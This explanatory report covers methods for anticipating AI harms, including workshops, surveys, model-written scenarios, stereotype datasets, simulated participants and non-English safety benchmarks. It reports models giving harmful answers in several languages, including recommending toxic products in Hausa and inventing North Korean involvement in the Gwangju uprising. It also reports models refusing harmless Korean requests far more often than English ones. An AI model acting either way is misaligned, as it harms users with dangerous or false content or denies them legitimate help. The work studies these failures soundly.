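Two experiments gave people short stories about harm. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with 38 ideas for health products, such as estimating a person's heart rate with a phone camera. A language model turned each idea into scenarios that specified the user, the patient, the hoped-for benefit, the possible harm and how things might go wrong. The model then simulated the characters and surroundings in each scenario and condensed the result into five sentences.

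People who read the stories spread their answers more evenly across 17 types of harm than people who read none, who put 79.1% of theirs into two types, privacy and well-being. The seeded workshops had no comparison group like this. The result suggests that people already have certain harms in mind before they see a model's material, and that the material may make them rely less on those ideas.

A group that spreads its answers evenly across types can still miss specific problems. Suppose each group gave 100 answers. The people without stories would have given 79 on privacy and well-being and 21 on the other 15 types. If the story readers had spread theirs evenly, they would have given about 12 on privacy and well-being and 88 on the rest. They would have covered many neglected subjects, but 12 answers can describe fewer distinct privacy and well-being problems than 79 can. Whether the readers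 missed any depends on how many of the 79 repeated one another.

The content of the stories also matters. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues worked with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI (RAI). Each practitioner first looked for fairness harms in their own project without stories, then considered a different fairness goal using two stories a model had written about that project.

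Some participants got stories from a single plain request, while the others got stories from a longer process designed to produce concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant ones. In one story from the longer process, maintenance software learns that few people use a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs, until the lift traps the one disabled employee who depends on it.

Readers of the plain stories added an average of 0.31 new categories of harm to those they had already named, compared with 1.38 for readers of the engineered stories. Several readers of the plain stories skimmed them or repeated harms they had listed earlier, and one asked to copy a story into the form. After reading an engineered story, a code-generation researcher who had dismissed the whole subject conceded that a model could favour code written by English speakers.

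Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that practice may explain some of the change between tasks, because everyone did the task without stories first. But practice cannot easily explain the difference between the two kinds of story. Readers of the engineered stories also spent twice as long on the second task (16.6 minutes against 8.3), so the extra time may account for some of their gain.

The benefits office's forty entries came from one plain request, so they resemble the plain stories more than the engineered ones. A caseworker might well skim the entries and agree with them without adding any of their own.

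### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would assign teams at random to four conditions, with the same system to consider and the same amount of time:

- no list at any point
- the model's list from the start
- the model's list from the start, with all its entries on one subject removed
- no list for the first half of the session, then the model's list

People who did not know which team wrote each entry would match the harms across teams. They would mark entries copied from the starting list so that these did not count as a team's own ideas.

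Counting losses is harder than counting gains because no team can do the task for the first time both with and without a list. Even two groups without a list would name different harms by chance. The researchers could measure that variation by splitting the no-list teams in half and comparing the halves, then compare an equal number of list-first teams with each half.

| Invented results | No-list half B | List-first teams |
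|---|---|---|
| Harms that half A also named, out of its 50 | 30 | 22 |
| Other harms people thought of themselves | 15 | 23 |
| Other harms copied from the list | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 45 | 55 |

Starting from the model's list changed which harms people thought of without increasing how many they thought of. The list-first teams named eight fewer of half A's harms than half B did, which suggests a loss beyond chance, but they also thought of eight more that half A had not named. The ten extra harms in their total were all copied from the model's list.

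A harm copied from the model's list is still useful for testing a system, and a harm that people no longer name is not lost if the model's list contains it. The researchers should therefore also add the full model list to every team's results and compare the combined lists. If teams that worked alone first had harms that the list-first teams lacked, the order of work would be the cause.

The most direct test of anchoring is the list with a subject removed. Privacy would be a good subject to remove, since people in the healthcare experiment readily named it without help. Readers of the shortened list should name fewer privacy harms than teams with no list if it anchors them to its categories, and at least as many if it frees them to think beyond them.

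Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the workshops so far. If 40% of no-list teams named a particular harm and only 20% of list-first teams did, reliably detecting that difference would take around 80 teams in each group by the usual statistical standards. Pooling the results for many harms would reduce the number of teams needed. Individuals would be cheaper to recruit than teams, but testing them alone would not show how a group's discussion strengthens or corrects an anchor. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with several systems, because the results for the companion chatbot and the kidney system already differ.

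Without waiting for the answer, the benefits office can ask the caseworkers to write down the harms they can think of and then show them the model's forty, the order many of Govers and colleagues' participants preferred. The caseworkers may spend some time on insults and leaked data, but the office will have a record of what they thought of before they saw the list.

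## What do affected people add, and can a model speak for them?

A Somali claimant knows what happens when a letter arrives that only her teenage son can read, which the caseworkers may not see from behind their desks at the benefits office. She belongs to an affected community, the people who bear a system's consequences whether or not they use it. Few of the studies so far included people like her.

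Expert panels are also far removed from her circumstances. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 specialists, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Of the 211 whose region is known, 167 came from North America or Europe and two from Africa.

In a participatory risk assessment, affected people help name or rank the harms. Researchers can run one as a half-hour survey or a day-long workshop, and the format affects which harms people name.

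### A survey of the public

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, surveyed 295 people in the United States. They recruited participants through Prolific and aimed for equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age bands.

Participants read about an invented technology, "Tech-X", which resembled the chatbots of the time, and about a much more capable version five to ten years later. They listed tasks that each could do and picked the one that AI would change most. The remaining questions were about that task. Participants described how AI could hurt people, first if someone misused it and then if it worked badly. They said who would suffer most and how serious the harm would be. Next they imagined that nobody ever built the application and described the harms and benefits of that. Finally, they said whether developers should build it.

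Asking separately about misuse and poor performance brought out different harms:

| Kind of harm | Share of answers about misuse | Share of answers about poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Social and psychological | 35.3% | 26.4% |
| Economic | 32.5% | 33.6% |
| Safety and security | 21.7% | 7.8% |
| Physical | 16.9% | 29.8% |
| Poor quality or reliability | 15.9% | 24.1% |

A survey limited to misuse would have made physical harm look much less important. It would probably also have missed the outdated appeal deadline, because that is a case of poor performance.

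Mun and colleagues compared these answers with a taxonomy by AI experts. The taxonomy either omitted loss of trust in AI, loss of trust in institutions and stalled progress, or described them in less detail than the public did. One participant thought that bad medical advice from an AI would make patients trust their doctors less. The experts had paid more attention to environmental costs and to the workers who label training data. Only four or five of the 295 participants mentioned environmental harm in either answer, and nobody in the Futures Wheel sessions had named it for any product. Asking the public is therefore not a reliable way to find environmental harms that a list leaves out.

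The comparison is loose because the experts were not answering the same questions. Three researchers worked out the categories from about a quarter of the responses, and GPT-4 then sorted the rest. Its agreement with the researchers was moderate to substantial, but it could still have hidden an unusual harm by putting it in a familiar category.

The survey's percentages suggest roughly how many people an assessor needs to ask. When asked about misuse, about 5.8% of participants mentioned loss of trust in institutions. By the formula used earlier for repeated answers from a model, a workshop of 12 similar people would have about a 51% chance of hearing this harm at least once, and it would need about 50 people for a 95% chance. For environmental harm, which 1.4% mentioned, the 12-person workshop's chance is 16%, and a 95% chance would require about 210 people. Discussion might prompt ideas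 that people would not have alone, but a small group can easily miss a harm that so few would name.

When asked what would be good about a world without the application, 26.4% of participants said that people would depend less on technology, and 13.2% said that people would turn to one another more. Each of these benefits is also a harm of building the application, of a kind that threat lists rarely contain. For example, when a claimant phones about her payment, the caseworker may tell her without being asked that her appeal is due next week. If the chatbot replaces that call, she loses the reminder even if all the chatbot's answers are correct.

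### Writing and reading stories

Another method is to have people imagine a harm in a particular setting through a scenario, a short account of a possible future. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 computing papers that used scenarios, 21 of them mainly about AI. They argue that a story helps people without technical training to judge a complicated technology. A story can also avoid some drawbacks of workshops, which take a long time and often have some people contributing much more than others.

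Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos used the method in *Anticipating Impacts* (2024). They asked 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators to write scenarios about how generative AI could harm the news. They then sorted the harms by theme. Their categories include lost jobs and misinformation, which most experts would list, but also addiction and loss of control.

Later, in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write the stories and asked members of the public who should prevent the harm in each one, and how. The researchers preferred GPT-4's stories because people's own stories tended to be more complex and to combine several harms, while a model could write about one at a time.

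That makes the answers easier to analyse, but it can remove details a tester needs. A claimant's account might begin with an old leaflet, continue with a chatbot that repeats it and end with a caseworker who says it is too late to appeal. A story written to illustrate "misinformation" could leave out the leaflet and the caseworker.

The readers also had no say in which harms the stories covered. Barnett and colleagues ranked the candidates using people's earlier ratings:

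priority = 0.4 × severity + 0.2 × plausibility + 0.2 × magnitude + 0.2 × specificity to vulnerable groups

The last term raises the score of harms that fall on a small group, which the benefits team's own scoring had pushed down the list. One of the researchers, a policy specialist, then replaced three of the top ten harms (changing job roles, clickbait and the dominance of a single political opinion) with lower-ranked ones that seemed easier to address through policy. This was reasonable for a study of remedies, but it means an expert decided which harms the public would discuss.

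### Workshops in Nigeria, Japan and Germany

The Global AI Dialogues gave participants more control. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in the summer of 2024 with 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. Local partners advertised through community groups and other channels, and the researchers selected from those who signed up to get a mix of genders, ages and knowledge of AI. The sessions lasted six hours in Nigeria and Germany and three and a half in Japan.

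Each group tried a chatbot and an image generator, then read summaries of local news about AI in education, public services and the arts. The group picked one subject and asked what would happen if generative AI became established there. Participants wrote consequences on sticky notes and arranged them in up to four rings, as in a Futures Wheel. When ideas began to run out, a facilitator handed out cards describing four kinds of risk from the academic literature. The participants voted on which consequences to discuss and rated their likelihood and severity. They then agreed on an aim for society and worked out who could achieve it and who might lose from it.

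The cards came after people had given their own ideas, so they were less likely to anchor the discussion and could still add a harm that nobody had thought of.

One worksheet asked who would not benefit from the group's aim or might suffer from it. The Nigerian groups, which all chose education, named people who cannot read, people who cannot afford mobile data, booksellers, and retired people who do not use AI but would suffer from other people's mistakes with it. Researchers already knew that cost and poor infrastructure limit access to AI in Africa, so not all of these harms were new to them. But if someone described a learning app to a language model and asked for a list of threats, the list could easily leave out booksellers, who never use the app.

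Letting groups choose their subject also left gaps. Ten of the 14 groups discussed education and only three discussed public services, none of them in Nigeria, so the workshops produced no Nigerian view of a benefits chatbot. The German groups that discussed public services speculated that successful AI would eventually reduce bias in official procedures. Expert taxonomies such as MIT's, however, list discrimination as a risk of AI. The public may be more optimistic than experts about some harms, and an assessor who relied on these groups alone might not test for bias.

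The dialogues were about what a desirable future would look like, so they are better evidence of how to draw out local concerns than of how many harms expert lists omit. A separate project with a similar name, run by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), reaches far more people. *How the World Lives with AI* reports on seven rounds of online deliberation with over 6,000 people in 70 countries. CIP chooses the questions for each round, so people have less freedom to change the subject than they would in a workshop.

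### Two ways to collect stereotypes

Testers use lists of stereotypes to check whether a model repeats them. These lists allow a closer comparison between what a model produces and what a community does. In 2023, two teams that shared some members, led from Google and Virginia Tech, published lists made in opposite ways.

In *SeeGULL*, Jha, Davani and colleagues (2023) had language models write the entries. They began with 100 known stereotypes about nationalities, 60 about Indian states and 22 about American states. They showed these to PaLM, GPT-3 and T0 two at a time and collected the new stereotypes the models wrote. Showing more examples at once led to fewer different stereotypes, much as a starting list may narrow what people think of.

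The models produced 80,977 different pairs of a group and a trait. The researchers scored each pair by how specific the trait was to the group and kept about 1,000 for each of eight world regions. Three raters from the region then said whether each pair was a stereotype they knew to exist there. At least one rater recognised 7,750 of the pairs about nationalities, and all three recognised 1,171.

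The raters could reject entries but not add them. Dev, Goyal and colleagues therefore asked people in India to write down the stereotypes they knew (*Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, 2023). They surveyed students at public universities in cities and suburbs across four regions. These universities reserve places for disadvantaged castes and other groups. Each student saw a few examples and then wrote five to 15 stereotypes in their own words.

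| | SeeGULL | Indian survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the entries | Three language models | 655 students |
| What other people did | 89 raters accepted or rejected entries | Researchers cleaned up spelling and wording |
| Stereotypes | 7,750 about nationalities, plus some about Indian and American states | Over 2,000 |
| Groups covered | 179 worldwide, plus states | About 500 that earlier Indian collections lacked |
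| Payments to raters or participants | $23,100 | 1,000 rupees each, or about $8,000 in total |

The fairest comparison uses 17 groups, defined by Indian state, that both the survey and earlier collections covered. SeeGULL and an older collection that researchers had built from word lists together held 33 stereotypes about these groups. The students added more than 140. If the reference set includes all of these stereotypes, the earlier collections covered about 19% of it (33 ÷ 173). The comparison counts only what the students added, so it does not show how many of the 33 they missed.

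SeeGULL also had no stereotypes about caste, religion or combined identities such as Muslim women. The survey found at least 121 about caste and at least 165 about religion. These are missing from SeeGULL because the researchers chose to ask the models only about nationalities and states. Even for the 17 states, the models may have written some of the missing stereotypes, which the researchers then dropped when they kept only the highest-scoring pairs.

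The additions raised the amount of bias found in tests. Dev and colleagues gave four older language models pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The loud person bought a cake". A model should answer that neither sentence follows from the other. With the earlier stereotypes about Indian regions, the models wrongly drew the stereotyped conclusion in 6% to 9% of cases. Including the students' stereotypes raised the range to 11% to 16%, so the shorter list had made the models look less biased than they were.

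Scoring the longer list was still a problem. To measure how offensive the stereotypes were, Dev and colleagues used ratings that Jha and colleagues had collected for 1,800 traits from raters in North America. Those ratings covered only 217 of about 1,400 traits in the Indian survey. Many of the unrated traits were Indian insults, so a scorer that relied on the ratings would miss some of the worst entries.

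The survey has omissions too. It was in English, 92.5% of participants were aged 18 to 24, and it did not reach north-eastern India, whose people face particular forms of discrimination. Some knowledge was very local. Only two students linked the Mangala caste with barbers, and both studied in suburban southern India. If the researchers had visited only city universities, the list would not have included that stereotype.

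By these figures, the survey was not much more expensive per stereotype than SeeGULL (about $4 versus $3), though neither figure includes staff or computing. However, only the models could cover 178 countries at that price, and both teams recommend using the two methods together.

### Harms that only insiders recognise

Affected people can also recognise harm in an answer that looks harmless to others. For *I Wouldn't Say Offensive But...* (2023), Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues held 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability. The participants rarely called its answers toxic or plainly offensive, but they objected to subtler stereotypes they knew from films and their own lives, such as the disabled person who exists to inspire others or needs a non-disabled rescuer.

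A classifier trained to detect insults would probably pass an admiring story about a brave wheelchair user. A rater who isn't disabled might pass it too. A team that saw only those results could conclude that the chatbot treated disabled people well. The focus groups gave the team an entry for its list and explained what a tester should look for.

### A model in place of participants

The team could skip recruiting affected people if a model could answer as a disabled person or a Somali claimant would. Simulated stakeholders can produce long lists of risks, as the network that recruited its own roles did, but their answers may still differ from those of the people they represent.

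Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) tested whether language models can stand in for human participants, using four models and 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. Their paper, *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups*, identifies two problems that follow from how developers train models.

Misportrayal happens because text on the internet rarely includes information about who wrote it. Much of what a model associates with the words "blind person" therefore comes from sighted people writing about blindness. When the model answers as a blind person, it may sound more like a sighted person's imitation than like a blind person.

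Models flatten the differences within a group because training rewards likely answers. Ten Somali claimants might have ten different worries, including one about a leaflet, but a model simulating ten claimants may give translation as the worry every time. Even if translation is the group's most typical concern, the list would still lack the unusual one that the office needed.

SeeGULL offers separate evidence that insiders and outsiders know different things. Jha and colleagues showed the stereotypes to raters in each region and to raters who identified with the region but lived in North America. Two of the three raters in North America recognised the stereotype of Nepalese people as mountaineers, while none of the three in the region did. Only raters in the region recognised the stereotype of the Portuguese as seafarers. A model trained mostly on English text may well reproduce the view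 from abroad.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found prompting methods that reduced both problems but didn't remove them. The models they tested are older than those of late 2026, and newer ones may imitate people better. The reasons they give for these problems would still apply to any model that learns mainly from unlabelled text and favours likely answers.

Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* that replacing participants with models conflicts with the purposes of involving people, which include representation and inclusion. This objection would apply even if a simulated claimant gave exactly the answers a real one would. The office would have the information, but the real claimant would not have had a chance to ask why it needs a chatbot, reject the office's questions or hold it to a promise.

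People affected by a system can act on a risk as well as name it. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. The recordings could support tools such as speech recognition. The community then kept them from outside companies, arguing that any technology built with them should benefit Māori people directly and that Māori people should build it. A model asked to list the risks of a Māori speech tool might have mentioned data ownership, but it could not have withheld the recordings.

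Defenders of simulation can reply that many teams will never recruit the people they need, or can meet them only once. A model can help them prepare for that meeting. It could suggest whom to invite, draft a scenario for participants to correct, or flag questions that would make no sense to someone who has never appealed a decision. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson themselves accept simulation in some cases, such as when taking part could harm people or when the model supplements human participants.

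This is a good use of a model as long as the meeting takes place. As with the caseworkers, the benefits office should ask claimants first and show them the model's material afterwards. It should also record which entries came from claimants and which from the model, so that later readers don't mistake a simulated worry for a real one.

### Who turns up, and what they can know

Real participants do not automatically speak for everyone affected. Birhane and colleagues point out that every invitation leaves some people out, typically the worst-off, people who read poorly, and people without the time or contacts to hear about it. The Global AI Dialogues paid participants and selected for variety, but could choose only from people who had signed up. At least 54 of the 76 participants had a degree, and around four in five had already used AI to generate text. The Nigerian participants raised useful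 concerns about people who cannot read, but those people might have raised different ones themselves.

The dialogues took about 400 hours of participants' time for 76 people, compared with roughly 120 hours for the 295 people in the Particip-AI survey. Preparation took more time, since facilitators had two hours of training and the researchers translated all the materials. Birhane and colleagues note that some of the benefits, such as confidence and shared knowledge, are gradual and intangible, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can make the work look wasteful.

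Participants also have to learn enough about a system to judge it, often for an organisation that will earn far more from the result than they will. If developers consult the same small community about every new product, its members may reasonably stop answering.

Affected people have more reason to stop taking part if nothing changes. Critics use the term "participation-washing" for consultations that organisations hold for appearance's sake or use to justify a decision they have already made. Birhane and colleagues quote a French poster from 1968 that conjugates "to participate" until the last line, which reads "they profit". The benefits office could invite ten claimants, thank them for mentioning the leaflet, drop the leaflet at the ranking stage and still truthfully report that it had consulted affected people. Laws can require consultation, but Birhane and colleagues warn that a workshop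 run by a private company cannot replace democratic decisions.

Some harms are also invisible to the people who suffer them. The claimant who appealed in the sixth week knows that she lost a payment, but she may think that she misread the date. If the office asks her whether the chatbot has ever harmed her, she will probably say no. Other claimants believe the wrong date but have not needed it yet. A workshop could still uncover the error if someone asked claimants how long they had to appeal and a caseworker or welfare adviser checked their answers against the law.

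## Which harms do safety benchmarks miss outside English?

The benefits office can invite its Somali-speaking claimants to a meeting, but a company whose chatbot answers in dozens of languages usually relies on benchmarks instead. Most safety benchmarks are in English.

*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications on the safety of language models. Its main finding, as reported in *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), was that over 90% of them covered only English. That leaves fewer than 30 publications for all other languages combined, including widely used ones.

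Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* that translated English benchmarks represent culturally rooted harms poorly. They also conclude that many languages with little digital text for training and testing models, especially African ones, have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other regions. Their review covers 50 papers, selected from about 1,500. Claude Sonnet did part of the selection, cutting 242 candidates to 70, and the researchers report that none of the papers it rejected turned out to be useful.

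One study in their review found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, recommended toxic local products as safe for people when it answered in Hausa, a major West African language. Someone writing a threat list in English would probably never have heard of these products.

### What a claim of many languages covers

Developers often support claims of safety in other languages by citing a dataset that covers a dozen or more of them. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked such claims one language at a time. They assessed the 25 Hausa, Swahili and French parts of 21 resources. For six kinds of harm, they recorded whether each part's test material was originally in that language or translated into it.

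| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Original | Original | Original and translated |
| Harassment | Original | Original | Original and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Original and translated |
| Extremism | None | Original, but only on incitement | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Original and translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or model-written | Original | Translated |

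"Original" means that people wrote or posted the material in that language, and "adapted" means that native speakers changed a translation to suit local culture. Neither African language had original material on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had nothing on self-harm at all. Onuoha and colleagues consider these the most urgent gaps because people often speak about both subjects indirectly, using idioms that a translated English question won't contain.

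A harm is more likely to get onto a list when people who speak the language have had a reason to study that harm. Swahili, for example, has original data on misinformation because an election prompted researchers to collect misleading Swahili tweets. French has none, so the amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain the gaps.

Dataset sizes can mislead too. One Swahili resource has 101,014 labelled items, but it merges three collections that other resources in the audit also use. The paper on another dataset describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 are available to download. A third project advertised 17,150 tweets in Nigerian languages but never released them.

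In one case, the audit could compare Swahili and Hausa directly because the same process had produced policy documents in both. The developers set a minimum translation score of 70. The Swahili documents scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4, but the developers released both in a collection that presents ten African languages as comparably covered. One native speaker had checked twenty samples in each language.

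The audit's six categories of harm also leave out fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili tests for both, so Onuoha and colleagues discuss those tests separately and exclude them from the table.

Onuoha and colleagues argue that missing test data leaves weaknesses unfixed. They cite a study in which a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. When other researchers repeated the work in 2026, newer models had largely stopped failing on single requests but still gave harmful answers in roughly 42% to 71% of longer conversations. For its six harms, the audit found only model-written, machine-translated tests of long conversations in Hausa and Swahili, which fits the argument. But according to the audit, failure rates in longer conversations were similar in English, where test data is plentiful, so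 a shortage of African-language data is unlikely to be the main cause.

The researchers found the datasets mostly by following citations and think they probably missed some in Hausa or Swahili. One person rated each part, with no independent second rating. The findings about individual datasets are easy to check, but a wider search could change the overall conclusions.

### Translating, adapting and writing locally

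A team that wants a safety test in Korean can translate an English list, adapt its details to South Korea, or write a new list from Korean sources. The choice determines whether the test will include fraud based on *jeonse*, a rental system in which a tenant gives the landlord a very large deposit instead of monthly rent and gets it back at the end of the lease. If the landlord hides earlier debts on the property, the tenant may never recover the money.

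Suppose the English list covers rental scams with a test question about advertisements for flats that don't exist. A translator could put the question into fluent Korean, and someone adapting the list could also replace the American city and website with Korean ones. Both versions would still be about nonexistent flats, so neither would test for jeonse fraud, which involves a real flat and a real lease.

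Adapting an English list can sometimes produce an entry for a local harm, but only if the list contains something close enough to prompt the idea. If the English entry had been about stolen deposits, someone who knew the Korean housing market might well have adapted it to cover jeonse fraud.

Choi and colleagues had a model with web search look for kinds of harm in each country's laws, social problems and documented controversies. They found jeonse fraud this way, and it became one of 25 subcategories specific to South Korea. The French list has its own 25, including "go-fast" drug smuggling, in which couriers drive powerful cars at high speed.

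A translated threat list leaves out every harm that the original leaves out, because translation adds no entries. Suppose an assessor knows of 50 harms that a chatbot could cause in South Korea, and an English list contains 35 of them. A perfect Korean translation also contains 35, or 70%, and a bad one may cover fewer because some entries lose their meaning.

Adapting an English list for another language changes only a small part of it. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a Korean benchmark for models that read images as well as text. For half of it, the researchers started with an English benchmark and had a model pick out the items with cultural content, such as a reference to a particular place. The model found such content in only 8% to 10% of the items. The researchers could only translate the rest, which were requests such as how to make a bomb.

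They therefore wrote the other half from Korean sources, including a survey of 98 social issues and posts in online communities. This brought in subjects that more work on an English list about bombs and drugs would not have, such as the May 18 Democratic Uprising, a 1980 pro-democracy revolt in the city of Gwangju. In one example, a model claimed, without historical support, that North Korea was involved in the uprising.

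Cohere's Aya red-teaming dataset contains harmful requests that people wrote in eight languages. Each request is labelled "global" if people almost anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if the harm depends on a particular culture or history. Testers can use these labels to report separate failure rates for global and local harms. A single average could hide a high failure rate on local harms if most of the requests were global. The audit's original French material on self-harm and sexual content comes from the French part of the dataset, which has about 900 requests.

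### Are local harms harder for models?

A local list is worth having if it includes harms that the English list omits, even if models handle those harms well. Models do not consistently fail more often on local harms.

XL-SafetyBench covers ten countries, each in its main language. It has 25 subcategories specific to each country and 25 that are the same everywhere, such as election disinformation. Choi and colleagues tested ten leading models from several companies and counted an answer as a failure if it gave even partial help with a harmful request. The models failed on 45.3% of the country-specific requests and 44.2% of the shared ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap, at 4.3 percentage points, and two models failed slightly less often on the country-specific requests.

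The choice of model mattered far more, with average failure rates ranging from 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8% for Mistral Large 3. The model that scored the answers also disagreed with native speakers on about 17% of a sample, so a gap of 1.1 points could easily come from scoring errors.

The design probably made the gap smaller than it would have been against a translated list. Choi and colleagues gave even the shared requests local details, such as the names of banks and messaging apps. They also kept only wordings that had already produced a harmful answer from an older model, which would tend to make different subjects similarly difficult.

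Nine of the 12 models that Kim and colleagues tested on KSAFE-MM failed less often on the Korean-specific requests than on those from the English benchmark. The average failure rates were 30.9% and 37.9%. The researchers warn against concluding that local subjects are easier, because the two sets of requests also differ in their images and wording. Changing the wording alone raised the failure rate of Google's Gemma 27B on the Korean-specific requests from 13.4% when they were plainly worded to as much as 74.2%.

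A fairer comparison keeps the request the same and changes only the local details. Kim and colleagues did this with some of the English benchmark's items and one model, Qwen3-VL 8B, which failed on 40.1% of the adapted versions and 37.4% of the plain translations. The difference is small and comes from a single model, so it is weak evidence that local details make a request harder.

### Local names and local norms

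Local harms are more clearly hard to detect when recognising them requires knowing a country's customs. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI systems tell harmful text from safe text in seven South-East Asian countries. Many were safeguard models, which companies use to block harmful requests to a chatbot and harmful answers from it.

The benchmark has three kinds of request. The first kind is general requests from English benchmarks, which were machine-translated and then corrected by speakers of each language. For the second, native speakers chose subjects from their own countries, such as festivals and public figures, and wrote a safe and a harmful request about each. The third concerns things that people in the country should not do. The subjects came from annotators and web searches, and templates turned them into requests for instructions or misleading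 articles.

The scores below are averages over the 24 systems in the published results. They run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a system was better at ranking harmful requests above safe ones.

| Kind of request | In English | In the local languages |
|---|---|---|
| General harms from English benchmarks | 87.9 | 82.5 |
| Local subjects, clearly safe or clearly harmful | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| Local taboos | 51.7 | 46.1 |

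The systems did better on clear requests about local subjects than on general harms. A request to attack people at a festival is clear even if the festival is unfamiliar. The systems scored about 36 points lower on taboos than on general harms, even in English, so most of that difficulty comes from a lack of information about the norm.

Some of the 36-point drop probably comes from the measure itself. A system that guessed at random would score roughly the percentage of harmful items in the set. The researchers labelled many of the taboo requests "sensitive" and then counted them as safe, which left fewer harmful ones. In a separate test of answers, where they counted sensitive items as harmful, the drop was still large, at 21 points.

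Native speakers also disagreed about some of these items. Four people labelled each item, and the researchers marked it "sensitive" when there was no clear majority. Thai annotators, for example, were split on whether criticism of the royal family was safe. Anyone who adds such a harm to a threat list has to decide whose view to apply in the test.

Telling a model to consider local norms helped only if it had already learned them. With that instruction, a model trained on a lot of South-East Asian text gained 7.3 points on taboo requests in the local languages, while GPT-4o lost 1.5 points and Meta's Llama 3.3 lost 2.7.

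A model that detects a cultural mistake when asked about it directly may still miss it in a longer task. In another part of XL-SafetyBench, Choi and colleagues tested whether models detect such mistakes in ordinary requests, such as a plan to thank someone in France with chrysanthemums, which signify death there. The ten leading models detected the mistake 83.2% of the time when it was the subject of a short question, but only 49.9% of the time when it was a passing detail in a longer task. Grok 4.20's detection rate fell from 83.9% to 25.4%.

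In most safety benchmarks, each item is directly about the harm it tests for. Someone who adds "gives culturally offensive advice" to a threat list and tests for it with direct questions may therefore greatly overestimate how well a model avoids such advice in everyday use.

### The effect of language and the effect of place

When a model fails in Korean, the cause could be the language, the Korean subject or both. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes using 1,235 requests about national security and public safety. People wrote, translated and adapted all of them without AI tools. The 670 requests that mention specific institutions, places or events each have four versions.

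| | American details | Korean details |
|---|---|---|
| In English | Original | Adapted |
| In Korean | Translated | Translated and adapted |

The other 565 requests have no local details and exist only in English and Korean. The researchers tested 14 models, four of them Korean, and gave each a harm score from 0 to 100 that put more weight on more dangerous information.

Switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average. Switching from American to Korean details lowered it by about 4, although the researchers had expected Korean details to increase harmful answers. All 14 models scored lower with Korean details when the request was in English.

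This contradicts many earlier studies, which found models less safe in languages other than English. Lee and colleagues suspected that their method was part of the reason, because they had refined the requests in English against mainly American models. Translation may have made the wording less effective without making the models safer.

To check, they reduced each request to one or two plain sentences. The models then complied with only 9.6% of them on average, and the difference between languages almost vanished, but only because the results for closed and open models offset each other. Closed models, such as Claude and GPT-5.2, complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean, while five open models complied 6.0 points more often. Testing either group alone would have given a misleading answer about whether Korean speakers get weaker protection.

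This study is the best evidence here on language and place, but it covers only one pair of languages and one area of risk. It also can't show what an English list leaves out, because the researchers kept the harmful aim of each English request and changed only the details to Korean ones. A harm such as jeonse fraud would therefore appear only if an English request had already described something like it.

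A model with a low failure rate in another language can also harm users by refusing harmless requests. Lee and colleagues found that some models refused such requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. A benchmark made up only of harmful requests will not detect when Korean speakers can't get answers to innocent questions.

Other models appear safe because they don't understand the request. Choi and colleagues tested 27 models built for particular countries. CroissantLLM, a French model, gave harmful answers to 8.0% of requests, properly refused 29.1%, and gave irrelevant or incoherent answers to the other 62.9%. Anyone who saw only the rate of harmful answers might choose it over a more capable model.

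Most of these benchmarks also tie each language to one place. XL-SafetyBench tests Germany in German and France in French, so it cannot show how a model treats Turkish speakers in Berlin. The benefits office has the same problem. Its Somali-speaking claimants live under the city's rules, but a list written in Somalia would probably not mention the city's appeal deadlines. An English list of local problems might include the deadlines, but its tests would not use the Somali leaflet. The office needs people who know both Somali and the city's rules.

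### What native speakers can correct

Writing a list for every country takes time, so most of these teams used language models to speed up the work. The teams varied widely in how much control they gave native speakers.

| Benchmark | What models did | What native speakers did |
|---|---|---|
| XL-SafetyBench | Proposed and shortlisted the harms, then wrote the requests | Rejected invalid items and ranked the rest |
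| KSAFE-MM, Korean half | Drew 550 topics from Korean sources, then wrote the requests and made images | Removed 17 invalid topics, reclassified others and checked the results |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, local subjects | Nothing | Chose 1,338 topics and wrote the requests |
| ROK-FORTRESS | Nothing until they answered the requests and marked the answers | Translated and adapted requests that security testers had written |

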